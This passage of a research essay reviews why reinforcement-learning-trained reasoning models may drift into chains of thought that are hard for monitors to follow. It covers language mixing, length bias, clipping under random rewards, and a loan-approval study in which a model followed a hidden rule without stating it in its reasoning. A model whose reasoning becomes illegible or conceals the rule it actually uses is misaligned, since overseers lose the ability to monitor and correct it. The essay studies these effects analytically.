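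The third theorem therefore gives little support to Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance. Capping their measure partly caps how reliably a model can be right. A rule against unreadable wording is a different constraint, and by the free-removal result it doesn't lower the optimal reward if some readable output earns the top reward. They also suggest that the theorem may explain why DeepSeek lost accuracy when it rewarded consistent language. However, the size of any real loss depends on how steeply reward rises with drift in practice, which they concede they haven't established.

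### What training is likely to do

A training run that goes directly to the least human reasoning fits the first theorem's definition, but an algorithm like GRPO would be very unlikely to find that reasoning. GRPO reinforces outputs the model itself produces, and a model trained on human text would almost never reason that way. Sullivan and Koller accept this and hold that RLVR allows drift but is not enough to cause it.

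There is some evidence that training stays near its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, basic reinforcement learning converges to the fully rewarded policy closest to where it started, even without a KL penalty. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions by four methods. At the same accuracy, the two methods that learned from the model's own answers changed the model less than the two that learned from outside text. The proof relies on assumptions about which policies a model can represent, which neural networks may not satisfy. Training can also end up further away than it needs to, as in Dymetman's toy model, which collapsed onto a single string when a more varied policy would have stayed closer to the reference.

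*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the token predictions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of its RLVR-trained versions at each position in text the trained versions wrote. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that here had no KL penalty, the predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions. With a more conservative recipe, the figure was over 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions. Where RLVR did change them, it mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible. This doesn't look like a model inventing a language, although changes at up to one position in six could well be enough for a new style.

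### The novelty hypothesis and its test

If RLVR tends to keep a model close to where it started, the strange language in released models needs another explanation. Sullivan and Koller propose that it comes from training on tasks that are new to the model. When a model can already solve a task some of the time, training can make the successful behaviour more frequent, which researchers call sharpening, and leave the model's language unchanged. When there is no suitable behaviour to sharpen, training has to discover new behaviour. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so the new behaviour may include new ways of using words.

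To test this with little compute, Sullivan and Koller chose models small enough that school maths would be hard for them. They used the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The task was GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems with worked solutions. They trained each model with DAPO and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions. They ran each method on each model with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

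After answering a question, the untrained models tended to make up further questions and answer those too, but the scoring program read only the last answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore also counted the cases where the first of several answers was right.

| Model | Untrained, last answer right | Untrained, first of several right | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
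| Llama | 2% | 6% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 1% | 2% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 20% | 41% | 79% | 63% |

Qwen's two untrained columns add up to 61%. About two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop once it had answered, which is sharpening. Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller take these larger relative gains as a sign of new behaviour, so their hypothesis predicts drift in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen.

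Sullivan and Koller couldn't measure drift as they had defined it, so they tested how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through, and showed each fragment, without the question, to three small chat models. Each reader had to guess the writer's answer, whether or not it was correct. They then subtracted the readers' success on the fine-tuned models' reasoning from their success on the RLVR models' reasoning, and summarised the difference across the cuts as the area under a curve. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

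| Comparison | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models read, best version of each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Chat models read, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Sibling runs read, best version of each run | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Sibling runs read, versions of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models were more accurate than the RLVR ones, and accurate reasoning may be easier to predict, so accuracy could have explained the gap. To check, Sullivan and Koller picked versions saved during training whose accuracy nearly matched. The gap remained, as the second row shows.

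In the last two rows, the readers were the other four runs of the same model and training method, differing only in random seed. Llama and Gemma runs trained with RLVR understood one another less well than the fine-tuned runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in a different direction, and that even a model trained on the same data might therefore be a poor monitor. But Qwen's RLVR runs understood one another much better than its fine-tuned runs did.

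The drift was mild. In one problem, a man takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. Llama's reasoning after RLVR includes the line "The cost of the dog is $100" but ends with the correct price for the grooming. In another problem, the model writes "2 - 25 = 23" and also gets the right answer. Sullivan and Koller read the first case as a change in what the words refer to, but it could also be a simple mistake by a small model. They acknowledge that nothing in these runs is as illegible as some of the reasoning from leading models.

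### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison lacks a score for the untrained models. Supervised fine-tuning taught Llama and Gemma to imitate tidy human solutions, which should make their reasoning easier to predict, so an RLVR model that hadn't changed its language could still score below them. The negative numbers show that the two kinds of training had different effects, but not which of them moved the model away from human language. The sibling result has the same weakness, because the fine-tuned runs all copied the same worked solutions and would naturally understand one another. It would help to know whether each RLVR run can follow its own cut-off reasoning much better than its siblings', since that would be good evidence of a private dialect.

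Whether a reader can guess the answer from half a chain of thought also depends on how much of the work has been written out by that point. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used a related test on 12 released models, in which weaker models continued cut-off reasoning and earned credit for correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and least repetitive model, but ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped the weaker models over the whole text. A model can do badly on such a test by skipping steps, even if it writes in normal English. The ranking was much the same whichever weak model did the reading, which supports the method.

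Sullivan and Koller checked that the models were using their reasoning. When they swapped a chain of thought for one of similar length from another problem, the model's original answer became much less likely. But the swap replaced the numbers as well as the wording, so it doesn't show whether any of the odd wording was useful.

The link to novelty is weaker still, because it rests on one model, Qwen, which was also larger than the other two and far more accurate throughout. Qwen may also have been trained on similar problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that a maths-specialised Qwen2.5 model, given the first 60% of each question in the well-known maths test MATH-500, could complete more than half of the questions word for word. That finding is not about GSM8K, but it suggests that Qwen's familiarity with school maths may come from its training data. This would fit the hypothesis,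 since the task would not be new to Qwen. But it would also mean that Qwen had already learned a standard way of writing solutions, which could keep its language stable whether or not RLVR was sharpening an existing skill.

Tripling a low success rate does not prove that a model has learned something new either, because making rare successes common is also a kind of sharpening. Sullivan and Koller sampled 64 or 128 answers to each problem because the untrained models succeeded so rarely, and DAPO could learn only from groups that contained at least one success. A stricter test would be whether the trained model solves problems that the untrained one fails even after hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about what RLVR does in general. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can build reasoning that was absent from the original model, while *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil,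 Not the Mind* (2026) attributes RLVR's gains in arithmetic to a change in the output distribution that leaves the model's internal representations of errors unchanged.

Gemma also fits the hypothesis poorly. It started with the lowest accuracy, so the task was presumably newest to it, yet it shows a smaller gap than Llama. Sullivan and Koller explain that a model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from and so can't drift far. That is plausible, but it implies that drift first rises with novelty and then falls, and three models are too few to test that.

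Sullivan and Koller say they had the resources only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found just one dataset that had worked solutions and that all three models could learn by both methods. They ran no experiment on the third theorem, but plan to add one along with more datasets. Until then, the novelty hypothesis is a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it, and there is already a possible counterexample. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers took models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained them on maths. Several set-ups produced high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens, although maths was hardly new to these models. This happened most at a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random during training.

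## Experiments that show the training algorithm making the choice

Those runs produced nonsense even though they rewarded correct answers on a familiar subject, so part of the cause is probably how training turns rewards into changes in the model. An algorithm such as GRPO learns from a small sample of answers, gives every word in an answer the same credit, and rescales and limits that credit to keep training stable. These steps can change a property that the reward ignores.

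### Sampling noise

Suppose a model mixes languages in a share p of its answers, and mixing has no bearing on correctness. Let θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of mixing, and treat it as a single number that training can adjust. For each question, the algorithm samples G answers. Let uᵢ be 1 if answer i mixes languages and 0 otherwise. Let Aᵢ be the answer's advantage, which in GRPO is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. An update of size η changes the log-odds by

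Δθ = (η/G) Σ Aᵢ(uᵢ − p).

The average change is zero because uᵢ − p averages zero and Aᵢ is independent of uᵢ. The change from a single group is usually not zero, because the mixed answers in that group may happen to be the right ones. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the variance of the change is η²p(1 − p)/G.

Successive changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates. With p at 10%, groups of 16 and η at 0.1, a run is typically about 0.24 from its starting log-odds after 1,000 updates, so the mixing share is roughly 8% or 12%. After 10,000 updates, the typical distance is about 0.75 and the share is roughly 5% or 19%. Real training averages each update over many questions, which reduces the noise. With 64 questions, these distances would be an eighth as large.

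A link between a property and success soon outweighs noise in training. If mixed answers succeed 50% of the time and plain ones 40%, each update raises the log-odds of a mixed answer on average. With one question per update, this drift exceeds the accumulated noise after about 17 updates. With a gap of one percentage point, it takes about 1,700. Noise therefore matters most in short runs and for properties with almost no link to success.

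A random reward is indifferent to every property of an answer, even correctness, so it shows the effect of noise clearly. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for maths. Each answer had an equal chance of earning a reward of 1 or 0. Without a safeguard called clipping, the expected update was zero, and runs with different random seeds diverged. A few reached high accuracy by chance, but the average showed no meaningful gain. Runs that avoided clipping through a change in batch size stayed closer together, but they also made only an eighth as many updates, so there was less noise to accumulate.

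Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with random rewards on harder competition problems, and its accuracy resembled a random walk over 20 passes through the data. They also show that, to a first approximation, unclipped random rewards tend to make the split between two options more uneven when the more likely option has less than 82.4% of the probability, and more even when it has more than that.

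### Credit for useless words

Giving credit to a whole answer also gives credit to its useless words, such as the stray "hat" in the prime-number example. If "hat" is equally common in right and wrong answers, the credit and blame cancel on average and leave only noise. If it is more common in right answers, training makes it more frequent whether or not it helped.

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that reinforcement learning can leave models with reasoning they no longer need. Early in training, some kinds of reasoning occur more often with right answers, so they become more common. If the network later learns to produce the answer directly, the reasoning no longer affects the reward, so training doesn't remove it. Once every answer in a group succeeds, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the text stays as it is.

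Biddulph's evidence comes from a loan-approval task. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to follow the rule but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers with no reasoning at all, and Arditi ran the test:

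| Condition | Decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Model reasons first | 99.5% |
| Model must answer at once, prompt still asks for reasoning | 73.6% |
| Model must answer at once, prompt asks only for a decision | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. The numbers support this only weakly. If guessing would be right half the time, the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing when it couldn't reason. The reasoning may have helped even without mentioning nationality, perhaps by giving the network more steps to compute. A fairer test would keep the format and swap in reasoning from another application, or let the model practice answering directly before measuring it.

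Another result from the loan study supports the argument better. Arditi and colleagues tried different hidden rules, some sensible and some perverse, such as approving only applicants with a negative net income. An untrained model that mentions net income will usually favour applicants who have more of it, which helps its accuracy under a sensible rule but hurts it under the perverse one. Training tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if using it was correlated with right answers at the start, and less often if it was correlated with wrong ones. So the starting model's correlations can predictably push an unscored feature up or down, even if the finished model no longer needs to write about the attribute.

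If the reasoning is useless, removing it should not lower the reward. Biddulph agrees with a commenter that a length penalty would probably remove it, but advises against one because it would also encourage the model to pack its reasoning into fewer, less readable tokens.

### Why wrong answers get longer

A reward for correctness doesn't depend on an answer's length, but the GRPO update does, because the formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Every token gets a push proportional to Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, where Aᵢ is the answer's advantage and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The division therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token, and among right answers it favours short ones.

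Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias after DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. They suspected that the formula caused some of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to think harder. They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They think programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text fills a window of fixed length.

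The opposite pushes on right and wrong answers cancel on average if the model can't distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one. But the text usually contains a clue that the attempt is failing, such as a contradiction a few lines back, and the model can learn to keep writing only when such a clue appears. This would explain why the bias shows up mainly in wrong answers.

The correction, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with each version. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising, so some of the growth probably helped. After the improvement slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter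 with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy held up. The experiment changes two terms at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, but only the division by length directly favours long wrong answers.

Other work supports this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones and found the same accuracy trends with or without the length bias. The correction has since become routine, and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it when answers get longer but no more accurate.

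Developers can therefore remove length bias, an unwanted property, without losing reward. They don't need to add a penalty, because the bias came from the algorithm and one change to the formula removes it.

### Clipping and the random-reward puzzle

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy close to the one that generated them, it uses clipping, which limits the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. A rewarded token whose ratio has passed 1.2 gets no further push upwards, and a penalised token whose ratio has fallen below 0.8 gets no further push downwards.

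Clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024, while a token at 0.85 would need an impossible probability of 1.02. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens while likely ones can keep rising, so even random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to write.

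With clipping on, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Before training, 65.0% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and made up the output. After training on random rewards, the share was as high as 95.6%. With clipping removed, either directly or by making only one update per batch, neither accuracy nor the share of answers containing code rose reliably.

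Python was strongly coupled to success in this model, and the same habit had a different value in others:

| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
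| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |

The last column reports a version of the forcing test for coupling, in which Shao and colleagues made each model open its answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. The Qwen2.5-7B result shows how this test can mislead. The model already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, so forcing could have switched at most 7.8% of them to code. Switching so few answers can't account for a loss of 19.4 points, so the forced opening must have done some other harm.

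When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for correct answers that contained no Python, its accuracy still improved. Rewarding any answer in the right format, correct or not, also improved accuracy, but the gain disappeared when they excluded answers containing Python. The format reward seems to have worked largely by getting the model to write Python more often, while a reward for correctness could also improve its reasoning in ordinary language.

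### How far clipping explains the result

The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, in June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues name clipping as the explanation, but Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

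The size comparison is weaker than it looks. Under random rewards, the ordinary part has no preferred direction, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A push one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match it after about 300 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are a more serious problem for Shao and colleagues, whose own unclipped runs sometimes improved too. Telling a real average gain from luck would take many more seeds than either team ran.

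Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less harm to strong models, which already get most answers right. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved under random rewards, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. Their formula explains why strong models fluctuate less but not why they improve, because under that formula correct answers receive exactly zero credit on average.

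The two teams agree more about how clipping affects the variety of a model's outputs. Chen and colleagues found that clipping steadily reduced the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, and that entropy rose without clipping. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens in sampled answers rose with clipping and stayed roughly flat without it. So clipping under random rewards seems to make a model's outputs less varied, even if it doesn't reliably make the model more accurate.

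The other main objection is that the test had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, which would explain why the model could complete so many MATH-500 questions in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8% of them, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of leaks. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this objection. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, but the gains from misleading and random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 edition, which was written after the models' training data ended. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

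The starting score was also unusually low. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with meaningless Latin filler, the untrained model scored 68.8%, almost as high as its score after training on random rewards. Liu and colleagues found that the same untrained model scored 69.0% with no prompt template and 50.6% with Qwen's own template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least raise scores more than a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training, before anyone claims it improved reasoning.

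These objections cast doubt on the gain in accuracy. They matter less for the coding habit, which rose from 65.0% to over 90% of answers whether or not the model had seen the test. But the evidence that clipping caused this rise comes from one team and mostly from one model.

### The pull of the starting model

A model's existing habits can have an advantage even without clipping. Suppose each complete solution to a problem has its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability. Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities of two correct solutions, and J the total probability of a correct answer. A basic gradient step on the expected reward changes ln(π₁/π₂) by

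η(π₁ − π₂)(1 − J).

The more common solution becomes more likely relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward. Suppose a model writes a correct English solution 30% of the time, a correct mixed-language solution 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. The first step adds 0.12η to the logarithm of the 3-to-1 ratio between the two correct solutions. An algorithm that multiplied the probability of every correct solution by the same factor would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. The reward and the starting model are the same in both cases, so the difference is due to the algorithm. This is a simplified picture, because a real network shares its parameters across solutions.

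Experiments show models settling on formats they could already produce before reinforcement learning. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning converged on one output format from the mix in the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already interrupted itself with "wait" or "aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but the answers in which it did so weren't necessarily more accurate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's answers.

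Training doesn't always favour a model's most common format. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but format was strongly linked to correctness and the model did better without code, so rewards for correct answers made code less common. Switching from code to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of the model's average gain across the rewards that changed its strategy.

Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that basic reinforcement learning ends at the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting policy also suggests that properties the reward ignores should mostly stay the same. This is reassuring when a successful policy is close to the start, but for hard tasks there may not be one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could control everything a model had learned beforehand. They trained models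 of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning written entirely in chess moves, and finally with GRPO on puzzles.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. The reward scores the chess moves, so this isn't direct evidence about style. It does suggest that closeness to the starting model is a less dependable guide on hard tasks, which is also where Sullivan and Koller expect language to drift.

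### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to find out which mechanism set a property is to repeat the run with new random seeds, because sampling noise pushes the property in different directions in different runs. Sampling noise may have contributed to Sullivan and Koller's result that Llama models whose training runs differed only in their seeds had trouble following one another's reasoning.

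If every run moves in the same direction, the likely causes are coupling and a bias in the algorithm. Changing the algorithm helps to separate them. For example, if wrong answers stop getting longer once the division by length is removed, the division was causing the growth. Length bias should consistently make wrong answers longer, while clipping should consistently push the model towards its existing habits. Giving credit to whole answers should move useless text in a repeatable direction only if that text happens to accompany success. Otherwise, the text should drift randomly.

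The pull of the starting model should preserve habits, at least those that are already dominant. Rare habits may disappear even if they are harmless. Preservation should be strongest on tasks the model nearly always gets right, because the rewards in a group then seldom differ and training has little to act on.

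## Experiments on language mixing and what it costs to suppress it

Researchers can use language mixing to test these causes against each other, because a program can easily detect it and several teams have trained the same model with and without a reward for staying in one language. In their reinforcement learning experiments, staying in one language reduced accuracy by anywhere from no measurable amount to 18 percentage points. The largest drops were in small models that reason much better in English than in the language of the prompt.

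### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that this may have happened because V3-Base was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. That would explain which languages R1-Zero used, but not why it switched between them.

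The KL penalty could have done little to keep the model from mixing languages. For R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, a smaller model in the same series, DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. If a model went from mixing languages in a tenth of its outputs to mixing them in all of its outputs, the penalty under the formula given earlier would be 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty for that change would fall to zero when the reference model was next replaced.

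Other habits that the reward did not score also changed during training. The number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in R1-Zero's reasoning grew five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent for the first 4,000 steps and became common only after step 8,000. Some of the overall growth may reflect longer answers.

For R1, the successor that DeepSeek meant people to use, the company added a language-consistency reward:

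R_language = (words of reasoning in the target language) / (all words of reasoning).

On an English prompt, reasoning with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones would earn a language reward of 0.9. DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same starting examples as R1. It ran about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning with the reward and about 5,000 without it. Language consistency held steady with the reward and gradually declined without it, though it stayed above roughly 85% even then. Accuracy on AIME, the American maths competition, was comparable in the two runs, but the run with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek gives no figures for either difference.

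Comparing R1-Zero with R1 can't supply the missing number, because DeepSeek changed much else between them. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a small set of readable reasoning examples, later fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks, and added a learned reward for helpfulness. R1 scores higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%) but lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Any of these changes could have caused either difference.

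DeepSeek's result is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, though later papers often cite it as a sign of this. Suppressing the mixing slightly lowered performance on one of two benchmarks, in one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Whether mixing helps

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for more direct evidence by counting switches between English and Chinese in models' answers to MATH-500, using a Chinese and an English version of every problem. On the Chinese version, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched at least once in 14.8% of its answers. After supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, the figure was 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained with RLVR, switched in 77.4% of its answers on the Chinese version but only 0.6% on the English version.

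Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers mixing, but they call the claim preliminary because the released models differ in more than the RLVR stage. Results from the DeepSeek models support the claim less clearly. R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its answers to Chinese problems, barely more than the 8.4% for the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3, while R1 switched in 27.1% despite its language reward. DeepSeek reported the reverse. Li and colleagues suspect that their decoding method caused the discrepancy, because it always took the most probable next token and so would have hidden switches that appear only in random sampling.

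They also followed a single GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, meaning it had been trained to imitate R1's outputs. On English problems, the share of answers with a language switch rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed answers initially scored 0.438 on average and single-language ones 0.281, so GRPO would have reinforced mixing. Mixed answers still scored higher at the next three checkpoints. At step 1,200 they scored lower, 0.555 compared with 0.611, but mixing continued to spread.

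This is suggestive evidence that mixing spread because it was associated with success, but the sample was small, apparently 64 answers per checkpoint, since every share in the results is a multiple of 1/64. The run may also be unusual, since the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from R1 never switched languages on English problems in the same study.

To test whether language switching itself matters, Li and colleagues blocked every English token outside mathematical expressions while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell 5.6 points from 90.6% (paired test, p = 0.0017), but accuracy rose on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. They think the model is better at these exam questions in Chinese and switches to English out of habit.

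The switches suggest why blocking them might hurt. Many were single words or technical terms. "Undefined", for example, takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two and is more ambiguous. Others were set phrases such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer". The model also sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, but usually still failed to solve the problem.

Li and colleagues then tested switches one at a time, by blocking a natural switch or adding an artificial one and letting the model finish. In 2,670 such tests on the entrance exam questions, the switch made no difference to whether the final answer was right in 76% of cases, helped in 14% and hurt in 10%. Some of the helpful and harmful effects must be luck, because changing any word in a long solution can change its final answer. It would help to know how often swapping one Chinese word for another also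 changes whether the answer is right.

Choosing when to switch languages seems to help a little. A small classifier that blocked or added switches based on the model's internal activations raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions. The standard deviations over five splits of the data were 1.0 and 2.1 points.

### The language matters more than the mixing

If mixing were useful in itself, a model free to use two strong languages should beat the same model restricted to one of them. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. They gave logic puzzles in six languages to three models distilled from R1, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The puzzles were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The researchers blocked all tokens outside one or more chosen scripts,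 such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters, during the reasoning but not the final answer.

For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script raised accuracy. In Hindi, the relative gain from Latin script was between 44% and 115%. Restricting the reasoning to the puzzle's own script gave the lowest accuracy. For Chinese puzzles, reasoning only in Chinese script was about as accurate as unrestricted reasoning, and restricting it to Latin script lowered accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them.

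So these models did better when they reasoned in a language they were good at, and having two such languages at once gave no further benefit. The test is coarse because French, English and Spanish all use the Latin alphabet, so a model restricted to Latin script on a French puzzle could still reason in English. The Chinese result doesn't have this problem. That result differs from the 5.6-point loss that Li and colleagues measured, perhaps because the puzzles need fewer English technical terms than maths does.

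Wang and colleagues also measured how much models mix languages when their language isn't restricted, using these puzzles and general knowledge questions in 15 languages. Mixing was rarest when the prompt was in English or Chinese, and more common in science and maths than in other subjects. They scored it by the entropy of the languages in a model's reasoning, which is zero when every line is in the same language. Mixing increased with difficulty. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the entropy was 0.11 on elementary maths, 0.32 on high school maths and 0.39 on college maths. A model that reasons entirely in English about an Arabic prompt also scores zero, so the measure misses that kind of inconsistency.

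An apparently contrary finding comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained a smaller model on logic puzzles in 2025. Wang and colleagues summarise it as showing that answers without mixing were more accurate. But if harder problems cause more mixing, mixed answers will be wrong more often even if the mixing is harmless. Comparing answers to the same problem would remove this bias. Li and colleagues add that the finding rests on a single puzzle dataset.

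A Korean experiment separates the choice of language from mixing more clearly, though it used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B write reasoning for Korean questions in three styles, then trained two smaller models to imitate each style. The mixed style was mostly English, with names, quotations and key terms left in Korean. In the columns below, maths covers translated competition problems, and culture covers Korean language, history and customs.

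| Language of reasoning | Gemma-3-4B, maths | Gemma-3-4B, culture | Kanana-1.5-8B, maths | Kanana-1.5-8B, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1% | 50.3% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Korean | 25.6% | 40.6% | 31.8% | 67.2% |
| Mixed | 55.8% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 74.6% |

Reasoning in Korean instead of English lowered maths scores by 22.5 points in one model and 28.7 in the other. The difference between mixed and English reasoning was much smaller, with mixing scoring higher in one model and lower in the other. Mixing helped both models on cultural questions, where translating a term into English can lose its meaning. The drop with Korean may be partly due to the teacher, Qwen3-32B, whose Korean reasoning could have been worse than its English reasoning.

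### How training slides into English

The experiments so far restricted a finished model or trained it by imitation. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), first titled *Cross-lingual Collapse*, examines what reinforcement learning does when nothing restricts it. The team translated GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, into five languages and used GRPO to train small models on one language at a time, rewarding only correctness.

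The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B in Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the Ukrainian share of the words in its reasoning fell from over 80% to 0.3%. Both changes happened mainly between training steps 100 and 250. The model ended up reasoning in fluent English, which would be easier for an English-speaking monitor to read, but a Ukrainian student could no longer follow the working in Ukrainian.

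Reasoning in English was clearly coupled to success. The untrained Llama got about 80% of the problems right in English, 26 points more than in Ukrainian. Yet the size of this gap doesn't predict which languages collapsed:

| Prompt language | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy before | Llama-3.2-3B, English words before and after | Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy before | Qwen2.5-1.5B, English words before and after |
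|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62% | 8.8% → 8.3% | 62% | 7.9% → 7.0% |
| Japanese | 56% | 2.8% → 3.3% | 36% | 1.5% → 2.5% |
| Korean | 47% | 7.6% → 14.7% | 39% | 1.2% → 3.1% |
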